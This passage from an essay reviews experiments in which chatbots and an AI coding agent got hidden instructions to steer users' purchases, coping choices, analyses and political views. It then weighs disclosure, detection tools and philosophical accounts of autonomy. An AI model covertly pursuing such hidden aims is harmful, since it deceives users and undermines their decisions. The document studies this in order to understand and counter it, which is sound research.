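Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people make hypothetical decisions with advice from GPT-4o. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others chose how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might be cheap at first but need a subscription that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget, and a harmful way of coping might be self-blame. People rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

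The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. The first was neutral and had instructions to act in the user's interest. The second had a hidden aim. Under its prompt, it earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and urgency.

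| Share of cases or people (per cent) | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Switched to the good option, financial | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Switched to the good option, emotional | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, financial | 0 | 13.2 | 28.9 |
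| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, emotional | 2.5 | 8.1 | 9.7 |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful financial choices, 35.8 per cent with the neutral chatbot and 62.3 per cent with the one that had a hidden aim. On those figures the gap is about 27 points rather than 33, which is still large.

Few people seemed to notice when the chatbot had a hidden aim, and between 76 and 87 per cent of those who used such a chatbot found it helpful. However, the researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, so the table counts only people who mentioned them in general feedback. Others may have been suspicious without saying so.

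The list of tactics did not lead to more harmful choices. In the financial scenarios, it may have made the chatbot easier to see through, though each group had only about 39 people. But even without the list, the chatbot was instructed to reason about the person's emotions and about vulnerabilities linked to their personality. The comparison therefore shows that textbook tactics added little to a capable model that was already trying to steer people.

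None of these chatbots disclosed a harmful aim, so the trial compares a helpful adviser with a harmful one, and part of the gap between them comes from the neutral chatbot's good advice. We don't know how many people would have chosen the worse tracker if the chatbot had admitted that its maker earned more from that tracker. The participants also weren't spending their own money.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of experiments with real stakes. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, finance or health. The model always had a covert goal. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative cues. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A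 control group read information cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, people could act on their view, including by committing money.

The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successful it was. This fits Sabour and colleagues' finding that tactics added little, and it means a developer cannot estimate a chatbot's influence just by counting the manipulative cues in its transcripts. Here too, every version of the model hid its goal, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of hiding it.

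### Quiet influence on experts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises a randomised trial that suggests experts can fail to resist an adviser with a hidden aim, even in their own field. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that 50 specialists in working out cause and effect from data did an analysis with an AI coding agent. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, they had about an hour to estimate what an advisory programme had done for the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then had to recommend expanding it or ending it.

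The task involved four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. Its hidden instructions were to make the best honest case for that answer, never to falsify data, and to switch to the other answer if the data clearly supported it.

The analysts chose the agent's answer 86 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. When they had already taken the opposite side, they switched 60 per cent of the time. A separate coin flip set which final recommendation the agent favoured, but its effect was smaller and not statistically significant (17 points, p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the coin flips alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent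 could apparently steer the conclusion through choices that looked merely technical.

When the analysts justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick, none of them suspected that anyone had told the agent which side to take.

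The agent did not lie, and the analysts could see that it was making recommendations, but not that a coin toss determined what it recommended. Disclosing this probably would not have solved the problem, because an agent with no such instructions chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. A company could truthfully state that this agent had no hidden instructions, and analysts might still let it settle most of their decisions.

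A simpler explanation for the agent's influence is that it stated its side before the analyst had taken one in 77 per cent of decisions. It also rarely explained why a competent colleague might disagree. In 39 per cent of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Both answers were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake in any single case. The analysts were new to farming data, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. More experienced analysts working on a subject they knew might have argued more.

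People can also give up their judgement to an AI that has no hidden aim. Anthropic studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that the model was displacing users' beliefs, values or decisions. In the conversations with these signs, users typically asked what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and accepted the answer with little resistance. Disclosure could not have changed much in these cases, because there was no hidden aim to disclose.

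### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Hidden influence had far less effect in a long trial on politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot app with the usual features of commercial ones and recruited registered voters from three US states. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the app, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks.

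One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. Everyone else used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers measured support for a basic income of $1,500 a month. The hidden argument shifted it by 1 percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the hidden argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation had one of 0.36.

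People in the open conversation also saw far more argument, so the comparison does not show that openness itself makes persuasion stronger. The hidden-argument chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of its conversations. Forty per cent of people never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app partway through to create more openings. When the subject came up, the chatbot devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

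The number of mentions does not fully explain the results. People who were predicted, from their earlier conversations, to give the chatbot many openings met more than twice as many hidden arguments as those predicted to give it few (1.87 against 0.78 on average), but their opinions moved no further. For people who met the argument because of the group they were in, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. An aside in a conversation about household bills may be a weak form of argument.

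An earlier test on the same app compared groups that saw more similar amounts of argument. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore influence people who are already discussing the subject.

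### Why the results differ so much

The gap between the two trials may exist partly because people have settled views about politics but none about an unfamiliar fitness tracker. However, the open conversation moved the same political views by 21 points, and the effect of the hidden argument did not depend on how strongly people held their views.

The subject people had come to discuss seems more important. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, participants wanted advice on a decision and spent at least ten turns on it, while the chatbot pushed one option. The analysts needed an answer before they could continue. The voters had usually asked about something else, so the chatbot had to bring up basic income without arousing suspicion. The trials also measured different things. People rated the products as soon as the conversation ended, but the voters might have seen their last hidden argument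 weeks before the final survey.

The woman with insomnia is more like the people choosing a tracker. She has raised the subject herself, has no firm opinion about treatments and may decide that night. A hidden aim is probably most powerful in cases like this, where a company sells what users already ask its chatbot about. Secret political campaigning through a general-purpose assistant looks harder, since only about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. But they point out that even a small shift could matter in a close election.

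### Why recognising a tactic should help

Researchers who expect disclosure to work usually rely on the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people learn over their lives what persuaders want and how they try to get it. Once someone recognises an action as a tactic, its meaning changes. A shop assistant's compliment may seem kind until the customer remembers that the assistant works on commission. Researchers often infer from the model that people will then discount the tactic or argue back. Friestad and Wright allowed for other responses, since a customer can recognise a sales tactic and still want the product.

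Working out a persuader's motive can take mental effort. In experiments that Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani published in 2000, mentally busy people tended to judge a flattering salesperson as more sincere than unoccupied observers did, but only when the sales motive was not obvious. This suggests that mental load may keep people from asking why someone is being nice to them, which is a more specific danger than step 3 describes. If so, a plain statement of the motive could be especially useful to tired people, because they would not have to infer it.

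But recognising persuasion does not reliably stop it. People who had the open conversation about basic income rated the chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them (by 1.55 standard deviations) than did people who had chatted about autumn. They also rated it as much more biased. They still changed their minds, perhaps because they thought its arguments were good. They might have moved even further if they hadn't noticed the attempt, but the trial had no group that heard the same arguments without noticing it.

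Some people also sensed the hidden argument. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations), and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could therefore lose customers by secretly persuading them, and that risk may restrain it more than users' resistance does.

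### What disclosure changes

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how well it persuades them. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the labels had no significant effect on the size of the shift. In experiments on flattery and on conspiracy beliefs, the AI's messages also worked about as well when people thought a human had written them. Tomaino's experiments suggest that a label could help the persuader, because people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less. One possible explanation, from the persuasion knowledge model, is that the label reveals no motive.

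Telling people about a bias has had mixed results. Velez and colleagues cite two encouraging studies from 2026. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that a chatbot became less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, and Reed Orchinik and David Rand found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helped protect people from political persuasion by AI. But Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, cites research in which warning people about biased AI did not help them avoid its effects. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, for example, had people write about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and always leaned one way. People's own opinions moved in that direction even when the researchers had warned them about the bias.

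The form of the influence may explain the difference. Someone who has been warned can look for flaws in a chatbot's argument, but when the chatbot finishes their sentence, the idea becomes part of their own writing and they have no one to argue against. The analysts who repeated their agent's arguments as their own seem closer to the second case, so a warning at the start might not have protected them.

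A warning can also make people too sceptical. Someone who hears that a chatbot is politically biased may reject everything it claims, including what is true. On the scrutiny test, a useful warning would make weak arguments less persuasive and leave strong ones nearly as persuasive as before.

Even people who believe a disclosure have to decide how far to correct for it. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was higher. When they had to disclose this, they inflated their advice even more, and the guessers did not discount it enough to make up the difference. A chatbot might not react to disclosure as those advisers did, but its users would still have to judge how much to discount its advice. They could know that a company earns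 commission on a treatment without knowing whether the treatment is slightly worse than its rivals or useless.

There is less evidence about disclosing the use of personal data. People rated the chatbot that read their heart rates and pupils as less persuasive once they knew about the sensing, but they all found out halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity might explain the change. Open personalisation also seemed to backfire in the flood-barrier experiment, though perhaps only because it made the answers longer.

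A notice at the start of a chat is easy to forget by the time it matters, so some researchers have built tools that intervene during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that marks manipulative tactics in messages from a chatbot with a hidden incentive. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a program that monitors a conversation for "dark patterns", or design tricks that steer users. When it detects one, it prompts the user to reconsider the exchange in their own terms. Users can dismiss the prompt in one version, but must type an answer to continue in another.

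Such tools could help people recognise persuasion when they need to, as the persuasion knowledge model requires. The harder test is whether people then decide differently. The survey for *AI Watchdog* measured awareness of dark patterns, trust in AI and susceptibility to misinformation, but awareness may not change decisions, since the voters in the open conversation were well aware of the persuasion and still changed their minds. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* comes closer to measuring decisions by asking people whether they intend to act on the chatbot's advice.

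A tool that flags tactics would also have found little in the honest, one-sided case that swayed the analysts. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues propose changing the advice itself, by having an agent give the best argument for every option or ask for the user's view before offering its own. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to show up somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could send it the same prompts over time and look for a new slant.

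These measures require less of users than disclosure does. A line disclosing the commission would help the woman with insomnia only if she read it at two in the morning and understood what it implied about the recommendation. If the chatbot had listed two cheaper treatments beside the one it recommended, she could have compared them, whatever the company hoped to sell her.

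## What autonomy requires, and which effects reduce it

Step 5 of the argument, that manipulation reduces autonomy, depends on which influences leave a person in charge of their own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) introduces autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulation or other distorting forces, which can make step 5 look true by definition. But everyone's motives come partly from other people, including parents, friends and advertisers, and philosophers disagree about which of these influences leave a person in charge.

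Suppose a man wants to stop smoking. He tells an AI system about his young daughter, his father's death from lung cancer and the times of day he finds hardest, and asks for messages that will upset him enough to put his cigarettes away. At four in the afternoon he receives a message describing his daughter at his funeral, and he puts them away without thinking it over.

Now suppose he never asked. A company that sells nicotine gum has bought data revealing the same facts, and it sends him the same words at the same hour, with a link to its gum. If he is less autonomous in this second case, the personal detail, the emotional content and the speed of his reaction can't explain why, because they are the same in both cases.

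### What makes a motive one's own

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can want to act on some of their desires and not on others. One addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, so when he gives in, he acts against his own will. Another is content to let the craving move him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), on the strictest accounts of this kind the contented addict governs himself even though he could not have resisted. Gerald Dworkin's 1988 account emphasises the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them.

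The smoker endorses his wish to stop, so on these accounts, strengthening it with messages he asked for helps him govern himself. But he would also endorse that wish if the gum company's message strengthened it. The two cases differ only if the company's message also gives him a desire for gum that he would rather not have.

A common objection is that other people can shape what a person endorses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. She does this gladly and seems to endorse her deference wholeheartedly, yet many philosophers hesitate to call her autonomous. Requiring her to endorse her endorsement would not answer the objection, because her upbringing could have shaped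 that second endorsement too.

On John Christman's account, people lack autonomy with respect to a desire if they would disown it after reflecting clearly on how it developed. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, give an example that shows why this history might matter. A neuroscientist who hates dogs secretly implants in her husband just enough new desires to make him give away the dog he loves. These desires fit with everything else he wants, so he would pass Frankfurt's test. Martin and Strudler think that if he found out, he should feel unsure whether the choice was really his.

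If the smoker learned that the company had bought data about his father's death, he might reject his sudden interest in gum but keep his resolution to stop smoking. He would have less reason to reject the messages he had requested, since he supplied the material for them. The test is hard to apply because people may judge an influence more favourably when the outcome was good.

Other philosophers, including Susan Wolf, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, ask whether a person's motives respond to the reasons for and against acting. Suppose the smoker's doctor has told him to avoid nicotine because of a heart condition. If the message makes him think so much about his daughter that he would buy the gum anyway, he is not responding to a strong reason not to. A less demanding version requires only that he can reason from his own beliefs and desires and change his mind accordingly. On that version,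 he can buy the gum autonomously even if he falsely believes nothing else will work.

Feminist philosophers have criticised theories of autonomy that treat people as forming their values alone. In 2000 Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar grouped several alternatives under the name "relational autonomy". Some are causal claims, for example that good relationships help people develop the capacity for autonomy. Others make social conditions part of what autonomy is, or require people to have enough self-respect and self-trust to form their own views. Suppose an AI system that is helping a man stop smoking keeps telling him he will fail without its messages. He might stop, and be glad of it, but come to doubt that he can run his own life. Accounts that consider only his decision to stop would miss this loss of self-trust.

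Autonomy may also require independence from other people's power. Marina Oshana argues that autonomous people must have real power over the important choices in their lives, so nobody living in slavery is autonomous, even if they are content. On this view, it matters what others could do to a person as well as what they do. The gum company decides when to contact the smoker and what to say, and the company behind the AI system he chose has much the same power if it can change the messages he gets without telling him.

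Critics reply that this view can deny autonomy to someone who freely chooses a life under authority, such as a nun. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) argues that including social conditions in the definition of autonomy has perverse results when people use autonomy to limit paternalism. If oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, others have one less reason to respect their decisions.

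### One choice or a lasting capacity

An effect that "reduces autonomy" could make a single choice less than autonomous, or it could weaken a person's capacity to choose autonomously. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, distinguish autonomous agents from autonomous actions. An adult who is heavily drugged or furiously angry may temporarily fail to act autonomously but still be an autonomous person. Similarly, some addicted smokers manage most of their lives well but are unable to control their smoking for years.

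A manipulative sale usually threatens a user's autonomy in only one choice. A lasting loss of autonomy would require more, for example that the user no longer practises making decisions. In *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, Hofmann (2026) warns that people who keep delegating tasks to AI have fewer chances to reflect and deliberate, and cites evidence that doctors became worse at assessing cancer in colonoscopies after working with AI. That evidence concerns a professional skill, so it does not show that people lose the ability to run their own lives.

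Many lost skills do no harm to autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. It argues that losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately, sense what matters to them or act on their values.

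The trials of AI persuasion have not tested for a lasting loss of this kind. Even the month-long trial of companion chatbots measured attachment and reliance, not how well people made decisions on their own afterwards. The smoker could run a crude test on himself by turning the messages off for a month. If he still didn't smoke, they might have helped him build self-control, whereas if he relapsed at once, they had probably been a substitute for it.

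### Does autonomy require deliberation?

According to the five-step argument, deciding without deliberation threatens autonomy. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly's best-known example suggests that people sometimes act better when they do not follow their deliberation. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed his society's morality, so he thinks he is helping to steal property and decides to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he cannot do it, and he puts this down to weakness. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because, after their time together, he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being, even though he could not put this into words.

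Arpaly uses the example of Huck Finn to explain moral praise, but its implications for autonomy depend on what autonomy is taken to be. Huck rejects the motive that leads him to help Jim, so on Frankfurt's account he seems to have failed to govern himself. If autonomy consists in responding to reasons, Huck governed himself better by ignoring his conclusion that he should turn Jim in than he would have by acting on it.

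Peter Railton argues more broadly that skilled people can act for reasons without deliberating. A good driver brakes and a good friend changes the subject without weighing up the options, and both usually have reasons for what they do. Deliberation itself depends on this kind of skill. People have to notice which considerations are relevant and sense when they have thought enough, and if each of these steps needed further deliberation, they could never begin deliberating.

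DeGrazia and Millum's definition covers such cases. In their view, an action is autonomous if the person does it intentionally, with sufficient understanding and sufficiently free of controlling influences, and if they decided, or could have decided, in light of their values. They add that the person does not have to consider those values at the time. A quick decision can therefore be autonomous if nothing prevented the person from stopping to think.

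Defenders of deliberation can reply that fluent responses deserve this trust only if people formed them in a sound way, since prejudice can also feel like insight to the person who has it. The driver's reflexes come from years of practice in which mistakes had visible consequences. A user's habit of tapping on every notification may come from an app whose developers tested thousands of designs to find which got the most taps. Both are fast and effortless, but only the driver's reflexes were shaped by what the driver had reason to do.

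The reply seems right, but it concerns only where a response came from, and a persuader can exploit even a soundly formed one. The smoker's reaction to the thought of his daughter at his funeral comes from years of loving her. The gum company used that love to sell gum, and the smoker has had no chance to test the link between loving her and buying this product.

### Consent, shared aims and the ability to stop

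The messages the smoker requested differ from the ones the company sent in three ways: he consented to them, the sender shared his aim, and he could presumably stop them.

Consent matters because it lets a person choose the method of persuasion as well as the goal. A smoker who asks an AI system for frightening messages to help him quit knows why they frighten him, and has decided in a calm moment that he wants this help when his resolve is weaker. Aylsworth applies the same idea to advertising in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, where manipulating someone's desires can be justifiable if that person accepts it or would accept it. But consent covers only what a person agreed to. If the AI system began to recommend gum on commission, the smoker could fairly object that he had asked for help with smoking, not for advertisements.

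The gum company partly shares his aim, since it wants him to replace cigarettes with gum, but their interests diverge once he is ready to give up the gum too. Even a completely shared aim would not fully replace consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation seems to support her autonomous choice and may be justified, but many people would still think it better if the friend could have helped her in some other way.

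The ability to stop keeps consent up to date. If the smoker can turn the messages off at any time, his continued use is some evidence that he still wants them. If he cannot, a decision he made months ago still gives the sender power over him. An unsubscribe link in the gum company's message would give him control over later messages, but not over the one he has already read. A similar option would do little for a user who had grown attached to a chatbot and found it painful to leave, which is one reason to test whether people can stop in practice.

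None of these conditions is enough on its own. A gambler may agree to receive a casino's messages and be able to block them, but the casino still gains when he loses. Patricia Greenspan argues that the problem with manipulation is the unfair terms of social exchange it sets up. This could explain what is wrong with the gum company's message even if the smoker's choice remains autonomous, because the company knows about his father's death and he knows almost nothing about the company.

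### Buss's argument against step 5

The most direct challenge to step 5 comes from Sarah Buss, who argued in 2005 that the value of autonomy has relatively little to do with why people should not manipulate or deceive each other. Martin and Strudler reconstruct the main argument, as it applies to deception, roughly as follows:

1. People act autonomously if they make the choice that they see as justified in the circumstances.
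2. Deception does not stop people from making such a choice.
3. So deception does not undermine autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

Manipulators usually rely on their targets to choose. The gum company needs the smoker to compare gum with cigarettes and decide to buy. Buss also denies that autonomous people would rationally refuse all manipulation. Courtship, for example, often involves concealment and calculated charm, and many people would not want to live without it. *Autonomy and online manipulation* also argues that some manipulation leaves autonomy intact on any plausible understanding of autonomy.

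Martin and Strudler argue against the first premise. They imagine that a person has fallen into a vat that keeps the brain alive and feeds it illusions, and "chooses" pancakes for breakfast every morning. The choice seems justified to the person, but the pancakes don't exist and the person has no mouth. They conclude that the deeper a person's factual error, the less the choice expresses that person's preferences. They make exceptions for errors that are the person's own fault and for reasonable gambles, such as sailing west from Europe in the hope of reaching India.

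On this principle, an honest mistake by a chatbot could reduce autonomy as much as a lie. Martin and Strudler have another argument, which applies specifically to deceivers. In a story by Kierkegaard that Buss also discusses, Johannes wins Cordelia's trust, makes her fall in love with him and then abandons her. When Cordelia trusted what Johannes told her, she let him decide what she would believe about him. By betraying that trust, Johannes took control of a decision she thought was hers.

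This argument applies well to chatbots because users often rely on them for facts they cannot easily check. If a company has its chatbot lie about a treatment, the user still chooses, but the company has already decided how the choice will look to her. The argument is weaker when the chatbot tells the truth and hides only a commission. The woman with insomnia would then be wrong about why she received the recommendation, though perhaps not about the treatment itself.

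Defenders of step 5 can also reply that people may accept charm and concealment in courtship partly because both sides do it and know the custom. It does not follow that people would accept the same from a company that holds data about them. Defenders can add that manipulation people would accept may not wrong them.

On Buss's own account of autonomy, people govern themselves unless they suffer from a psychological or physical affliction severe enough to distort their reasoning, such as intense fear, anxiety or fatigue. This has the odd consequence that the woman with insomnia might have lacked autonomy at two in the morning, before the chatbot replied.

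Whether Buss is right depends on what autonomy includes. If autonomy is only the power to make up one's own mind, most manipulation doesn't reduce it, but deception often does if autonomy includes a fair chance of getting what one is trying to get. The broader reading seems closer to why people care about autonomy, but even then step 5 holds only for some manipulation. Manipulation that doesn't reduce autonomy can still be wrong. Massimo Renzo, for example, argues that manipulators leave a person's capacity to respond to reasons intact but exploit it for their own ends.

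### Disempowerment in real conversations

People can also lose autonomy when nobody is manipulating them. Sharma and colleagues, of Anthropic, the University of Toronto and another research group, looked for such effects in their sample of Claude conversations. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. This definition combines a concern for authenticity with the idea that people need accurate beliefs to govern themselves.

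A transcript rarely reveals what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- Reality distortion potential is severe when, for instance, the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential is severe when a user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI.
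- Action distortion potential is severe when a user hands over many decisions and actions across different parts of life.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The other two kinds each occurred in between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software.

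In the conversations with potential for reality distortion, the AI seldom invented facts. More often, it agreed too readily with what the user already believed, or gave confident answers about things it could not know, such as another person's feelings. In conversations about personal decisions, it often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Users typically asked for these responses, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead them. On most accounts, therefore, they were not manipulated, though some may have become less autonomous.

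The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found these for reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent, and found none for value judgements. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages later said, "it wasn't me". These rates probably understate the problem, because many people who regret following advice never return to the same conversation to say so. But regret is an imperfect sign, since someone may regret a message they chose freely if it got a cold reply.

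The ratings are fairly rough. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. The potential to disempower someone also falls well short of actual harm. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a doctor has the potential to disempower patients by knowing more and controlling their prescriptions, but good doctors use this position in their patients' interests.

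In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that users' actions or value judgements had been distorted. People seem to notice when they have acted out of character more easily than when they have come to believe something false.

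This matters for training, because developers use people's preferences to shape their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not much change how often disempowering ones appeared. Training with such a model would not fix the problem, though it might not make it worse.

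### Feeling in control

Surveys about autonomy usually ask people how much control they feel they have. Han and Ko (2025), in *Consumer Autonomy in Generative AI Services*, tested whether small design choices affect this feeling. In their first experiment, 332 South Korean adults used a generative AI tool to summarise government policies. Some could choose among the AI's answers or ask for changes, and others could not.

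On a difficult task, this choice raised people's ratings of their own autonomy from 4.96 to 5.38 on a seven-point scale. On an easy task, the rise from 5.20 to 5.34 was not significant. Han and Ko report that the effect differed significantly between the two tasks, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.15, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People who felt more autonomous also trusted the AI more (correlation 0.52) and were more satisfied (0.62). In a second experiment, presenting the decision as a responsibility shared between the user and the AI increased perceived autonomy more than explanations or feedback did.

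These results are useful to designers, but they are weak evidence about autonomy. A company could let people choose between two answers that both favour its product, and they might feel more in control without having more control over what they bought. If the feeling also increases their trust, they may check the answers less carefully. Similarly, many of the data analysts in Anthropic's trial saw a recommendation as their own after Anthropic's AI agent had steered their choice of methods.

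People may also feel less in control after learning that a cherished plan will not work, even though they are now better able to choose one that will. A better measure of autonomy than feeling in control would be to compare people's decisions with what they choose after learning what the persuader hid, or to ask them weeks later whether they still stand by the decision. Both measures have flaws, since people also change their minds for ordinary reasons.

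### When persuasion increases autonomy

If false beliefs can reduce autonomy, a persuader who corrects them can increase it. The conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories are a plausible example. A man who cuts off his family because he wrongly thinks they are part of a plot might want to protect himself from real enemies, but cutting off his family does not achieve that. An AI system that persuades him of the truth gives him a better chance of acting on his own values. Hofmann adds that AI can tell people about options they did not know about and point out the framing in messages from others.

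Frankfurt's account does not support this conclusion, because a person can endorse their motives just as fully before a correction as after it. The correction may be good for them without making them more autonomous. The case is strongest if autonomy requires some contact with the facts, as it does for Martin and Strudler and for Sharma and colleagues. Anyone who condemns deceptive chatbots on that ground should also credit honest ones that correct people's mistakes, even when they use persuasion that people did not ask for.

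But the same kind of conversation can also persuade people of false conspiracy theories. A person who believes whatever a chatbot tells them has not become better at finding the truth, even if that belief is true. A correction does more for autonomy if it gives reasons that the person can check and use in other cases.

Correcting someone's facts is also different from choosing their values. Suppose the smoker thinks that after thirty years, quitting would no longer do him any good. An AI system can show him evidence that it would still lower his risk of disease, and he can then weigh that against the pleasure he gets from smoking. If the system then insists that no pleasure could be worth the risk, it is doing some of the weighing for him. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering them, even when it is meant to help.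 If the smoker accepts the evidence and decides to keep smoking, the conversation may still have made him more autonomous, though a health service that counted only how many people quit would record it as a failure.
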